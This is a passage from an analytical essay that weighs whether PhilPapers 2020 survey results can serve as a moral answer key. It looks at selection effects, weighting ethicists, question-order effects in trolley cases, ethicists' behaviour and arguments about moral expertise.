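where *c* is the correlation, *a* the overall share giving the answer and *g* the first group's share of respondents. Among those who took a side, 86% think abortion permissible and 22% are theists. The gap comes to 54 points, which means that about 44% of theists and 98% of atheists think abortion permissible. With those figures, the two-way share falls below 80% once a third of the profession is theist.

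This is an approximation, because Bourget and Chalmers calculated their correlations on a five-point scale that distinguishes accepting a view from leaning toward it. The free-will table provides a check on the formula, which predicts a gap of 40 points there, while the real gap is 34. If the theism gap is shrunk in the same proportion, theists are at about 50% and atheists at about 96%. The near-consensus then fails when 35% of the profession is theist, which is close to the unadjusted result.

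For the invited population to reach that point, nearly 40% of non-respondents who take a side would have to be theists, compared with 22% of respondents. Nothing in the survey suggests so large a difference. But the figure also depends a good deal on who is invited. Theists made up 12.5% of respondents at the departments comparable to those of 2009, which are mostly highly ranked, and about 22% at the rest. A survey that also included very small departments, many of them perhaps at religious colleges, might find more theists.

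Even if every non-respondent were a theist, slightly more than half of the philosophers who took a side would still think abortion permissible.

### Gender and nationality

Characteristics other than religion also predict moral answers. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers reported that philosophical views in the earlier survey correlated with age, gender and nationality. The same formula turns the 2020 correlations into approximate two-way shares.

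| Answer | Group | Share | Comparison group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley | Women | 73% | Others | 85% |
| Capital punishment impermissible | Women | 92% | Others | 78% |
| Capital punishment impermissible | US nationals | 74% | Other nationals | 88% |
| Abortion permissible | US nationals | 82% | Other nationals | 91% |

The formula probably exaggerates these gaps a little, as it did with free will. Still, women make up only about a fifth of respondents. If they made up half the profession, and men and women answered as they do now, support for switching would drop from 83% to about 79% of those who took a side and would no longer be a near-consensus. Opposition to capital punishment would rise from 81% to about 85%, making that near-consensus more secure.

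The effects of nationality look modest, but most of the countries in the sample are fairly alike. Ipsos (2020) asked the public in 25 countries about abortion. The share who said it should be permitted, either whenever a woman wants one or in certain circumstances, ranged from 24% in Malaysia to 88% in Sweden, with the United States at 64%. If the societies philosophers grow up in influence their views, a survey of philosophers drawn evenly from those 25 countries would probably show less agreement.

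Someone building an answer key can allow for some of this by checking each answer within groups as well as overall. Large majorities of male, female, American and non-American philosophers oppose capital punishment. A large majority of atheist philosophers consider abortion permissible, but theists are split roughly in half. Marking "permissible" as correct therefore relies partly on philosophers' opinion about God, which is strange in a test of moral judgment. But requiring a majority within every group would let any group veto an answer, however bad its reasons, so it seems better to keep the question and publish the breakdown.

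### Why philosophers differ from the public

The philosophers on Bourget and Chalmers's list are much less religious than the people around them. Pew Research Center's *When Americans Say They Believe in God, What Do They Mean?* (2018) surveyed more than 4,700 US adults and found that about a third believed in a higher power other than the God of the Bible. Baptist Standard's *Most Americans believe but not always in the God of the Bible* reports that another 56% in the survey believed in the God of the Bible.

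If 56% of philosophers were theists, and theists and atheists kept their present opinions, around 70% of those taking a side would think abortion permissible. Counting belief in any higher power as theism would lower this to between 50% and 55%. Neither figure is an estimate of public opinion, since religious philosophers aren't typical believers. It is also difficult to compare philosophers with the public directly, because pollsters tend to ask about law. Pew Research Center (2022) asked Americans whether abortion should be legal and let them answer "it depends" to several questions, while the philosophers were asked whether a first-trimester abortion is morally permissible.

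It is not obvious that a survey of philosophers should be reweighted to resemble the public. Creationists are rarer among biologists than in the general population, but few people think a survey of biologists should correct for this, because learning biology tends to lead people to give up creationism. If studying the arguments about God similarly makes people less likely to believe, then philosophy's shortage of theists is a result of expertise, and reweighting would discard that expertise. But if theists are scarce because they avoid philosophy or fail to get hired, the shortage isn't evidence about God or abortion.

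Philosophy may filter out some people before they enter. A devout student interested in the big questions may choose theology instead if she expects philosophy classmates to find her beliefs silly. Others may leave or not be hired because of their religion, politics or style of thinking. The Point argues that philosophers need a "brand" to find work, meaning a clear account of their subfields and of their approach to particular questions, and doubts that this has much to do with being a good philosopher. This requirement filters for manner more than for moral opinions, though the two may be connected, since someone who distrusts quick verdicts about trolley problems is also likely to be bad at self-promotion.

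Nathan Ballantyne draws a more general conclusion in *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014). Many people who could have become philosophers didn't, because of war, poverty, prejudice or a job offer from a law firm. Some of them would have been as able as the philosophers we have, and they would have found arguments and objections that nobody has thought of, including some against views that philosophers now hold. Ballantyne argues that knowing this can be a reason to give up those views, even though we can't say what the missing arguments are.

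One reply is that the missing philosophers would have found new arguments on both sides. If chance alone kept them out, their absence is a reason to be less confident in general, but not to think that the present majority errs in any particular direction. But if the profession puts off religious people, for example, it would lack mainly the arguments they would have made, and the agreement on abortion would be partly an effect of their absence. How strongly Ballantyne's argument counts against any one answer therefore depends on how people come to enter the profession or stay out of it.

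*The Psychology of Philosophy* (2021) offers a little evidence about how temperament relates to philosophers' views. David Yaden and Derek Anderson gave 314 professional philosophers the 2009 survey questions along with measures of personality, well-being and life experience. Personality and demographics barely predicted their views, but a few other traits were better predictors. For instance, philosophers with more interest in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists.

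This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out a selection effect. If only people of a certain temperament get through graduate school, philosophers will all be fairly similar in temperament, and a trait that hardly varies can't predict much. To detect a selection effect, researchers have to compare philosophers with people who didn't become philosophers.

In *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), Helen De Cruz looked at religious belief more directly by asking philosophers of religion where their opinions came from. She concluded firmly that irrelevant factors such as upbringing and education influence what they think, and more tentatively that this is a reason to worry. The worry isn't decisive, since a belief can start at home and later survive a great deal of criticism. Her study also covers one small field and relies on people's own accounts of how their views developed,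 which are not always accurate.

Among philosophers who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, most views shifted by less than two points. The share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7%, though individuals may have changed in opposite directions and canceled each other out. Eleven more years of reading, teaching and arguing barely changed the group's opinion on God, so if reflection explains why philosophers are less religious than other people, it must have changed their views earlier, probably when they were students. Departments changed differently from individuals, and Bourget and Chalmers found that much of this difference came from younger faculty arriving with different views. Veganism, for example, is more common among younger philosophers.

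The 14-point difference between American and European philosophers over capital punishment is also some evidence against the view that reflection alone formed their opinions, since they read many of the same articles. But about three quarters of the Americans who take a side still reject the death penalty. Upbringing seems to affect how large the majority is, but not which side has it.

### What evidence would separate filtering from reflection

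The best study would follow people from before their first philosophy class until some of them had permanent jobs. The gap between philosophers and the public on any question is the sum of three parts:

1. the difference between the public and everyone who starts studying philosophy;
2. the difference, at the start, between all those beginners and the few who will become professionals;
3. the change in the professionals' own answers between their first year and their appointment.

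A filter would show up in the first two parts and reflection in the third. The calculation is simple, but it requires asking the same people the same questions over ten or fifteen years. It also requires a comparison group of people who study other subjects, because many people change their moral and religious views in their twenties whatever they study.

A large third part wouldn't show why students come to agree with their teachers. They may do so because the arguments are good, or because agreeing is comfortable and helps with references. Researchers could look at students whose teachers hold a minority view. If those students still move toward the professional majority, imitating the teacher can't be the reason.

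Researchers could test the filter more quickly in two ways. They could send hiring committees matched applications that differ only in the writing sample's conclusion, with one candidate defending abortion and the other opposing it in an equally good paper. They could also ask people who dropped out of doctoral programs what they thought about the survey's moral questions when they began. If those who left had held the minority view much more often than those who stayed, at least part of the agreement would come from attrition.

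Researchers can test the effect of reflection on people who never wanted to be philosophers. In October 2018, Carnegie Mellon's Program for Deliberative Democracy held a public forum on abortion with Temple University's Institute for Survey Research, and surveyed the participants as they left. A similar forum could take a random sample of citizens, give them good arguments from both sides, and survey them both on arrival and at the end. That would show whether ordinary people move toward the philosophers' answer when they think about the question. If they did, it would be decent evidence that reflection helps explain the philosophers' answer, since graduate schools hadn't selected these people. If they didn't, it would be weaker evidence against that explanation, because one day of discussion is very little compared with a philosopher's training.

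## Deciding whether ethicists' answers should count for more

The PhilPapers figures count every respondent equally, so a logician who hasn't thought about animals since graduate school affects the result on eating meat as much as someone who teaches animal ethics every year. It seems natural to give ethicists extra weight on moral questions, or to use only their answers, since people who write cardiology exams don't poll dermatologists.

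Giving ethicists' answers more weight would change little for most of the survey's moral questions, because ethicists and other philosophers mostly agree. Eating animals is the exception. Among philosophers who take a side, most applied ethicists think eating meat is wrong, while most other philosophers think it is permissible.

### Where ethicists differ from other philosophers

A specialist effect is a difference between the answers of philosophers who specialize in a question's area and everyone else's. To find these effects, Bourget and Chalmers linked each question to one or two areas of specialization. The table shows the effects that matter most for a moral answer key. The percentages leave out "other" answers, and anyone who endorsed several options counts under each.

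| Answer | Area of specialization | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnivorism | Applied ethics | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| Genetic engineering permissible | Applied ethics | 82.8% | 75.8% |
| Switch the trolley | Normative ethics | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Push the man | Normative ethics | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Deontology | Normative ethics | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Would enter the experience machine | Value theory | 12.9% | 16.4% |

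Whether the answer on eating animals changes depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether eating meat is permissible, most other philosophers say yes and most applied ethicists say no. If the answer key keeps the survey's three options and marks the most popular one correct, the answer probably stays the same. Omnivorism has the support of 41% of applied ethicists, and vegetarianism and veganism split the other 59%, so one of them would need more than two thirds of that share to overtake it. In the profession as a whole, vegetarians outnumber vegans by only about three to two.

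Ethicists would also need a lot of extra weight to change the majority. Of the 1,590 people who chose among the main options, 53.3% endorsed omnivorism. That figure lies between the 40.6% and the 55.1% in the table, at a point which implies that about one in eight of these people work in applied ethics. If a fraction *f* are applied ethicists and each of them counts as *k* people, the weighted share for omnivorism is

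(40.6*kf* + 55.1(1 − *f*)) / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) percent.

With *f* at one eighth, counting each applied ethicist twice lowers the share to about 52%. It reaches 50% only when each counts as nearly four people, so it would take a strong preference for specialists to reverse the majority.

How far ethicists differ from philosophers overall also depends on who counts as an ethicist. Bourget and Chalmers report that 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics, the study of general theories of right and wrong, favor vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. Both percentages count "other" answers in the total. The gap is much larger for applied ethicists, who are more likely to have read and taught the arguments about animals.

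Ethicists and other philosophers agree on the switch case, and the agreement is slightly stronger among ethicists. Genetic engineering is a harder case, because applied ethicists are near consensus but other philosophers are not. However, only about 110 applied ethicists took a side, and 82.8% of them gave the same answer. The margin of error is about seven points, so that share isn't clearly above an 80% threshold.

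Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The published list includes every difference that passes a 5% significance test, and such a test will usually produce several false positives across a hundred questions. The 3.5-point gap on the experience machine could easily be one of them.

Abortion and capital punishment, the two strongest candidates for an answer key, aren't on the list. Ethicists may still differ slightly from everyone else on them, since about 130 applied ethicists took a side on each and a sample that size could miss a gap of five points. But a gap that small wouldn't overturn a majority of 81% or 86%.

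### Learning and self-selection

Selection effects are a problem for specialists, as they are for philosophers in general. Applied ethicists may object to eating meat more than other philosophers do because they have studied the arguments, or they may have entered the field because they already cared about animals. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust them over other philosophers.

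Philosophy of religion shows how large this problem can be. Among its specialists, 77.8% endorse theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. Similarly, 73.7% of the specialists say a designer explains why the laws of physics are suitable for life, compared with 12.5% of other philosophers. If specialists' answers always took priority, an answer key for the whole survey would list theism as correct.

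Most atheist philosophers would reply that religious people are drawn to the philosophy of religion. That is reasonable, but one could equally reply that people who already care about animals are drawn to applied ethics. The survey can't settle either case. Bourget and Chalmers think there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' views extra weight where specialization influences views and not the reverse, but they warn that "our data do not speak directly to the direction of influence". They add that the data don't show whether specialists are more often right.

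We can at least work out how much self-selection it would take to produce each gap. Let *s* be the share of specialists who hold a view and *p* the share in the whole profession. If studying the subject changed nobody's mind, people who hold the view must have been

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

times as likely to enter the field as people who don't. For theism, *s* is 0.778 and *p* is about 0.22, so theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as others to specialize in philosophy of religion. That is a lot, but it isn't absurd for a field whose main topic is God. For objecting to meat, *s* is 0.594 and *p* is 0.467, so the objectors would have to be only about 1.7 times as likely as others to go into applied ethics. A student who worries about factory farming might well be that much more interested in a subject that discusses it.

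So self-selection could explain the whole gap on eating animals without any strong assumptions, but a modest effect of studying ethics would explain it equally well.

Self-selection is a less natural explanation in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box. Among decision theorists, 22.7% would take only the closed box, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. Few people probably take up decision theory because they feel strongly about taking both boxes, and most have probably never heard of the problem before they study the subject. Specialization does sometimes seem to change what philosophers think. It is harder to say whether it improves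 their thinking, because decision theorists may simply learn which answer their colleagues respect.

Moral questions also differ in how likely people are to have views on them before studying philosophy. Few people become ethicists because they already had strong views about trolley problems, so the small difference between ethicists' answers and other philosophers' answers on that question is probably not due to prior commitment. But people do have opinions about eating meat before they study philosophy, and some have already given it up. An easy way to learn more would be to ask applied ethicists whether they first objected to eating meat before or after they took a course on the subject. Their memories might be unreliable, but their answers would still provide some evidence.

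### Whether order affects philosophers' judgments

Counting ethicists' mistakes to find out whether they are better judges would require a list of correct answers, which is what the survey is meant to provide. Psychologists can instead test for a kind of error they can recognize without knowing the right answer. If someone's verdict on a case depends on which other case they read first, at least one of the verdicts they would give is wrong.

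In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave matched moral cases in different orders to more than 300 philosophers, as well as to other academics and people outside universities. The cases concerned three topics that ethicists know well. The first was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The others were the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck, which concerns whether people deserve more blame when their carelessness happens to turn out badly.

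The order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed those of the other groups. It also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the general principles behind the cases. This second effect is more worrying because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct unreliable reactions to cases, and they can't do that very well if the principles shift along with the reactions.

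In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether thinking more carefully makes philosophers' judgments less biased. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The cases included trolley problems and a choice between medical programs that people judge differently depending on whether it is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The delay didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers were as susceptible as a comparison group of other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the very issue.

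### The order effect in the 2020 survey

The 2020 survey found the same effect in a much larger group of philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers had predicted that the order of the two trolley cases would matter, and they compared people who saw the footbridge case first with people who saw the switch case first. The table gives two-way shares.

| Who favors switching | Footbridge case first | Switch case first |
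|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 77.5% | 89.2% |
| People who would push the man | 98.5% | 100% |
| People who wouldn't push the man | 67.1% | 83.6% |

(In the published paper, the table with the figures for everyone appears to have its column labels the wrong way round. The paper's text and its breakdown by footbridge answer both indicate that seeing the footbridge case first makes philosophers less willing to switch, and combining the figures in the breakdown gives about 76% and 88%.)

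A difference this large would arise by chance about two times in a hundred million. For an answer key, the size of the effect matters more, because support for switching is comfortably above an 80% threshold with one question order and below it with the other. The two-way share of 83% for the whole survey is roughly the average of the two, so it combines two groups whose answers differed because of question order.

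The difference of nearly twelve points also means that at least that share of the philosophers who took a side would have judged the switch case differently if the order had been different. The true share could be higher, since some may have moved in the opposite direction and canceled others out.

The order seems to affect mainly people who refuse to push. They have just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, so some of them apparently oppose using the switch too, to be consistent. People who have just agreed to push have no reason to hesitate about the switch. Order has less effect on the footbridge case. Support for pushing was 25.3% in one order and 30.6% in the other, a difference that is only weakly significant.

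Learning probably doesn't explain why the philosophers' answers depended on the order of the cases, because nearly every professional philosopher already knows both cases and the standard arguments for treating them differently. The footbridge case does give a reason to doubt that numbers settle the matter, and it is sensible to respond to reasons. But if it is a good reason not to switch, it is also a good reason when the switch case comes first.

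To keep the trolley question, a survey could show philosophers both the switch and footbridge cases, let them revise both answers, and count only the final ones. If the final answers still depended on the order of the cases, the question wouldn't be suitable for an answer key. Letting philosophers revise their answers would be better than using only people who saw the switch case first. Those people resemble a model that gets the switch question on its own, since neither has just read the footbridge case, but a judgment doesn't become more reliable because the person making it wasn't thinking about a similar case.

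### How common order effects are

Most of the survey's questions seem much more stable than the trolley cases. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as the footbridge case with ethical theory and God's existence with fine-tuning. They tested each pair in both directions, and none of the eighteen comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

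They then checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions. At the strict cutoff they used, chance should produce about one hit, and they found two. One was the effect of the footbridge case on the switch case. The other involved cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false. Cognitivism got 80% when the question came before one about whether concepts are innate or learned, and 61% when it came after. Nobody had predicted this, and the two questions have no obvious connection, so it may well be a fluke.

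This is reassuring about large effects but less so about moderate ones, especially on the additional questions. Roughly 800 to 1,000 people took a side on both questions in a typical pair involving abortion. With about 400 people in each order, a difference would have to be nine or ten points to pass the strict cutoff. A six-point order effect on abortion or capital punishment could therefore easily have gone undetected, though it would matter a good deal at an 80% threshold.

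Answers to these questions may still be steadier, because philosophers who think capital punishment is wrong have usually thought so for years and also meet the question outside philosophy. Trolley cases, by contrast, are designed to provoke two strong, conflicting reactions. Leaving such puzzles out of an answer key would remove the survey's best-documented source of instability, but it would also remove a question on which ethicists agree.

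### Changes between 2009 and 2020

Another way to test stability is to ask the same people again. Among philosophers who took both surveys, the share who favored switching fell from 74.8% to 67.4% when "other" answers and skipped questions are included in the total. Counting only answers for or against switching, the share fell by six points.

A real change of mind on that scale would be a serious problem for an answer key, but the order effect alone could produce nearly all of it. The footbridge case was new in 2020, and about half of the respondents saw it before the switch case. Even if philosophers' views hadn't changed, the two-way share should have fallen by nearly six points, from about 89% to 83.4% (the average of 89.2% and 77.5%). Among the returning respondents, it fell by almost exactly that much.

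This calculation applies the order effect measured across all respondents to a smaller group, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it makes a real shift in opinion about trolleys look unlikely.

The next largest changes on moral questions were about moral theory. Among the same people, the share endorsing only consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, while the share endorsing only virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several theories, which by itself lowers the exclusive figures for all of them. To allow for this, Bourget and Chalmers calculate a "swing", the change in an answer's share relative to the average change across all the options. On this measure, consequentialism lost 4.0 points and virtue ethics gained 4.4. Changes of that size would not overturn a large majority.

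No one has published a comparison of how much ethicists and other philosophers changed their views, so the survey can't show whether ethicists' views are more stable. Repeating the survey would provide the first chance to measure how stable the answers on abortion, capital punishment and eating animals are.

### What ethicists do

Some people doubt ethicists' authority because of how ethicists behave. If years of moral reflection don't make someone kinder or more honest, perhaps they don't improve that person's opinions either.

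In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at universities in five US states. Of those who received the questionnaire, 58% returned it. Respondents rated various kinds of conduct on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own conduct. The researchers could also check official records of voting and of membership in the American Philosophical Association, the main professional body for US philosophers.

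The groups differed most in their attitudes to eating the meat of mammals, but much less in what they ate.

| Attitude or behavior | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

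The ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other departments to rate eating meat as bad. The share of ethicists who had eaten meat at their last evening meal fell between the shares for the other two groups, and the differences were only marginally significant. Ethicists were more likely to say they never ate the meat of mammals, but answers about weekly habits are less trustworthy than answers about a specific meal. Of the respondents who reported eating such meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before. If their reports were accurate, that figure should have been no higher than about 14%.

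Other topics showed a similar pattern. About 60% of ethicists thought it was bad not to be registered as an organ donor on one's driver's license, compared with 42% of professors in other departments, but about two thirds of each group were registered. More ethicists than other professors rated regular blood donation as good, but hardly anyone in any group gave blood often. According to voting records, all three groups voted equally often. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no issue on which ethicists behaved significantly better than both comparison groups.

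Ethicists weren't noticeably more honest either. Among philosophers who didn't appear on the association's membership list, 44% of the ethicists and 39% of the others said they were members. Some may have forgotten to renew, and the list may have had a few errors. Professors in other departments reported more contact with their mothers than either group of philosophers did.

Most of the earlier studies that Schwitzgebel and Rust describe found no sign that ethicists behave better than other philosophers. When philosophers at a conference rated the overall moral behavior of colleagues in their own departments, most rated ethicists no better than specialists in metaphysics and epistemology. Ethics books seem to go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. In one exception, environmental ethicists left less trash behind in their conference rooms.

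### What their conduct implies about their answers

The natural reply is that knowing what is right differs from doing it. A doctor who smokes can still be right about lung cancer, and an answer key needs only the doctor's opinion. Schwitzgebel and Rust include a version of this among four simple hypotheses about moral reflection:

1. Reflection leads people to moral truths and improves their behavior.
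2. It changes neither their attitudes nor their behavior.
3. It helps people find excuses, so that their attitudes shift to fit what they were going to do anyway.
4. It leads people to moral truths but doesn't change what they do.

The first and fourth hypotheses would justify using ethicists' answers, but the second and third wouldn't. The figures on meat fit the fourth best. If ethicists had been adjusting their principles to suit their diets, they should have become more accepting of eating meat, not less. Many of them condemn eating meat but still do it, which at least suggests that they didn't form the opinion for convenience.

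The figures are also mild evidence against self-selection. If people went into ethics because they already objected to eating meat, their diets should differ from other philosophers' diets about as much as their opinions do, but what they ate at their last evening meal didn't differ that much. The evidence isn't stronger because ethicists were more likely to avoid mammal meat altogether, and a person can care about animals for years before giving up meat.

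No single hypothesis fits all the other topics. Ethicists who thought more highly of voting voted more often, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors in other departments. That could mean reflection brought their behavior into line with their principles, or that frequent voters found reasons to admire voting. For keeping in touch with one's mother, philosophers outside ethics showed the closest match between attitude and behavior, which none of the hypotheses predicted.

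None of these studies measures whether ethicists' opinions are correct. A group could hold strict views about eating meat, vote regularly and be wrong about the morality of both. The research does show that bad behavior is a poor reason to ignore ethicists, and that their training doesn't protect them from order effects. Neither finding justifies giving an ethicist's answer four times the weight of another person's.

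The finding on meat does look solid. Ethicists and other philosophers differed by 15 points in Schwitzgebel and Rust's 2009 survey and by 14.5 points in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, even though the two surveys worded the question and classified ethicists differently. Anyone building an answer key therefore can't dismiss the disagreement as noise.

### Choosing whose answers to use

Someone building an answer key could single out many groups besides ethicists. Rob Bensinger, who wrote about the 2020 results online, prefers the figures from the departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey. His choice of whom to trust rests on a prior view about which philosophers are reasonable.

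That view may be correct. Most of the comparable departments qualified through their scores in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy programs, and their members presumably had to impress many other philosophers to get their jobs. But they also differ from the profession in ways not obviously related to being reasonable. Bourget and Chalmers note that the group has more philosophers based in the UK, more from the analytic tradition and fewer theists. People's own views on theism will determine whether they see the last difference as a sign of good judgment or a bias.

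The choice of group hardly matters for the switch case, where the two-way share at the comparable departments is only about two points higher than the overall share. For ethical theory, a different theory comes first in each of three reasonable-looking groups. The figures in the table are for people who endorsed a single theory in 2020, and the total includes skipped answers.

| Group | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism | Deontology |
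|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 24.4% | 20.9% | 19.2% |
| Comparable departments | 18.2% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| People who took both surveys | 18.7% | 23.7% | 20.8% |

Virtue ethics leads among all respondents, deontology among philosophers at leading departments, and consequentialism among experienced philosophers who responded twice. Someone writing the answer key could therefore find a respectable reason to mark their favorite theory correct. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, which is another reason not to choose among them.

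Even if specialists' answers count for more, it isn't always clear which specialists a question belongs to. Abortion is a standard topic in applied ethics, but some arguments about it depend on whether people have souls, which is closer to philosophy of religion. The correlation between working in philosophy of religion and thinking abortion permissible is −0.42. Converted the same way as the correlation for theism, this means that only about 40% of philosophers of religion who take a side think abortion permissible. Giving them the question would reverse the answer that philosophers agree on most.

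It helps to choose the group before looking at its answers and to apply the same rule to every question. A rule that gives applied ethicists priority on meat but doesn't give philosophers of religion priority on God needs a justification that doesn't depend on their answers. One possible justification is that applied ethicists changed their minds because of what they studied and philosophers of religion didn't. The survey doesn't show whether this is true.

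Until someone finds out whether ethicists' answers should count for more, the safest policy is to count all philosophers equally but leave a question out of the answer key if ethicists and other philosophers fall on opposite sides of it. If the two groups agree, the weighting doesn't matter much. From the survey, this policy removes only the question about eating meat, which was too close to count as a near-consensus anyway. Extra weight for ethicists would matter more in a new survey whose questions depend on details that ethicists have studied and other philosophers haven't, such as how paying for organs affects the people who sell them.

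## Judging whether agreement among philosophers is evidence of moral truth

Giving ethicists extra weight makes sense only if studying ethics makes people better at answering moral questions. Treating philosophers' agreement as evidence at all requires that they get these questions right more often than not.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of them are moral experts, which is a dispute about how reliable one person is. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer to the separate question of how much evidence a thousand people's agreement adds.

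### Singer's case for moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading English-speaking philosophers denied having special authority on moral questions. C. D. Broad wrote that philosophers had no information about right and wrong that the public lacked. Singer (1972) replied in *Moral Experts* that working out what to do is often difficult, and that some people are better prepared for it than others.

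One of Singer's examples is eating meat. Someone deciding whether it is right needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, whether a vegetarian diet is healthy, and whether giving up meat would leave the world with more food. She then has to decide which facts matter, combine them with her moral views, and allow for the chance that her taste for meat is biasing her. Most people don't have time for all this, and people who can tell a good moral argument from a bad one do it better. Singer concludes that a person with time, information and this skill can expect to reach a well-founded answer more often than someone without them.

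Singer also answers Gilbert Ryle, who thought that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest man isn't an expert in anything. Singer agrees that honesty is often simple. But if a rich man overpays you, and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief, caring about both honesty and charity doesn't settle which matters more.

Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, gives examples of how skill in argument can expose conflicts between moral beliefs. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who decline to save a distant child at a similar cost. The traditional doctrine of the sanctity of life holds that all human lives have equal worth whatever their quality, yet it allows doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has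 permanently lost consciousness. Singer thinks the usual excuses for that exception rely on a judgment about the patient's quality of life. Finding such a conflict shows that at least one belief has to change, but not which one. Singer admits that someone could escape his conclusion about distant children by saying it is fine to leave the child in the pond.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, gives an argument for the reliability of moral philosophers that readers are less likely to resent. People who face a difficult moral decision usually put it off while they gather facts, think about similar cases, look for bias in themselves and talk to friends. They do this because they expect to judge better afterward. Moral philosophers do the same things for much longer, with training, a literature to draw on and colleagues who raise objections. If a little preparation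 makes people more reliable, a lot of it should make philosophers more reliable than the average person.

The argument seems right about errors that come from haste, ignorance or forgetting a consideration. It is less convincing about errors that philosophers share, because colleagues can't point out a bias they all have. Lohmar accepts that philosophers probably have biases, but doubts that these are both peculiar to philosophers and strong enough to cancel the benefits of so much reflection.

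### Nothing like the weather to check against

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks there are correct answers to moral questions and that deferring to a moral expert is no worse in principle than deferring to a physicist. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she explained that the difficulty is finding the expert. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside, or judge a shoemaker by wearing the shoes. But Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard, a leading follower of Kant, give different answers to moral questions, and people can tell which of them is right only by using their own moral judgment. People with poor judgment, who most need an expert, will therefore choose a poor one.

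McGrath also thinks Singer's standard for moral expertise is too low. In later work, Singer listed five qualifications: logical reasoning, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would count as experts, and that professors who have all five qualifications still contradict their colleagues.

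The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness and suffering they cause, an expert would mainly need to be good at predicting consequences. An Aristotelian would look for someone of good character, so would take more interest in how ethicists behave. Choosing people because they publish philosophy therefore favors some views of what moral judgment requires.

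Good doctors and tax advisers, like moral experts, are hard to identify. *Moral Deference* (2018), a post on a personal blog, points out that people rely on others' recommendations and sometimes end up with quacks. Even if individual patients can't judge their doctors, someone can check results across many patients, because patients recover or die regardless of what anyone thinks of their doctors. A commenter on Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, makes a similar point that it is reasonable to trust a mathematician without following the proof, because engineers use results from the same field to build bridges that stay up. Ethics has no comparable results against which to check philosophers' answers.

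People can still check an adviser's expertise indirectly, because they can notice inconsistencies or factual errors without knowing the right answer. In the interview with McGrath, Pierson applied this to the boards that approve medical research. Their members are often unfamiliar with the official definition of minimal risk, and different boards disagree about which research meets it. That is a good reason to doubt their expertise, even for someone with no view about any particular study.

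Philosophers would have mixed results on such checks. They are good at finding contradictions, but the order in which they see two trolley cases affects their verdicts about as much as it affects other people's. McGrath also says that many don't bother to learn the relevant empirical facts. These checks can only disqualify people, since a fanatic can be consistent and well informed.

McGrath suggests that if you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come around to your view, I have some reason to trust you next time. Pierson and Gibert asked whether this reasoning also applies on a historical scale. Jeremy Bentham argued that animal suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill that women should have equal rights, long before most people agreed. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath accepts that such a record would count in favor of utilitarianism, provided someone also examined the records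 of rival theories.

This is an awkward argument for surveying philosophers, however, because reformers who are ahead of their time disagree with their contemporaries, including other philosophers. An answer key based on majority opinion in Bentham's day would probably have contradicted his views on animals. Schwitzgebel also mentions cases where philosophers agreed with their contemporaries: Aristotle's defense of slavery, Kant's views on wives and servants, and the consensus among philosophers in favor of the First World War.

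Schwitzgebel nevertheless thinks that, from a detached point of view, the best guess is that the experts are right. He gives three other reasons why a person might not defer to them. Understanding a moral truth for oneself is valuable, a community that tolerates unusual opinions may learn more in the long run, and an apology means more from someone who sees why it is due. These reasons are mostly about what people lose by deferring, so they don't count against using the experts' views as an answer key, which only has to be accurate.

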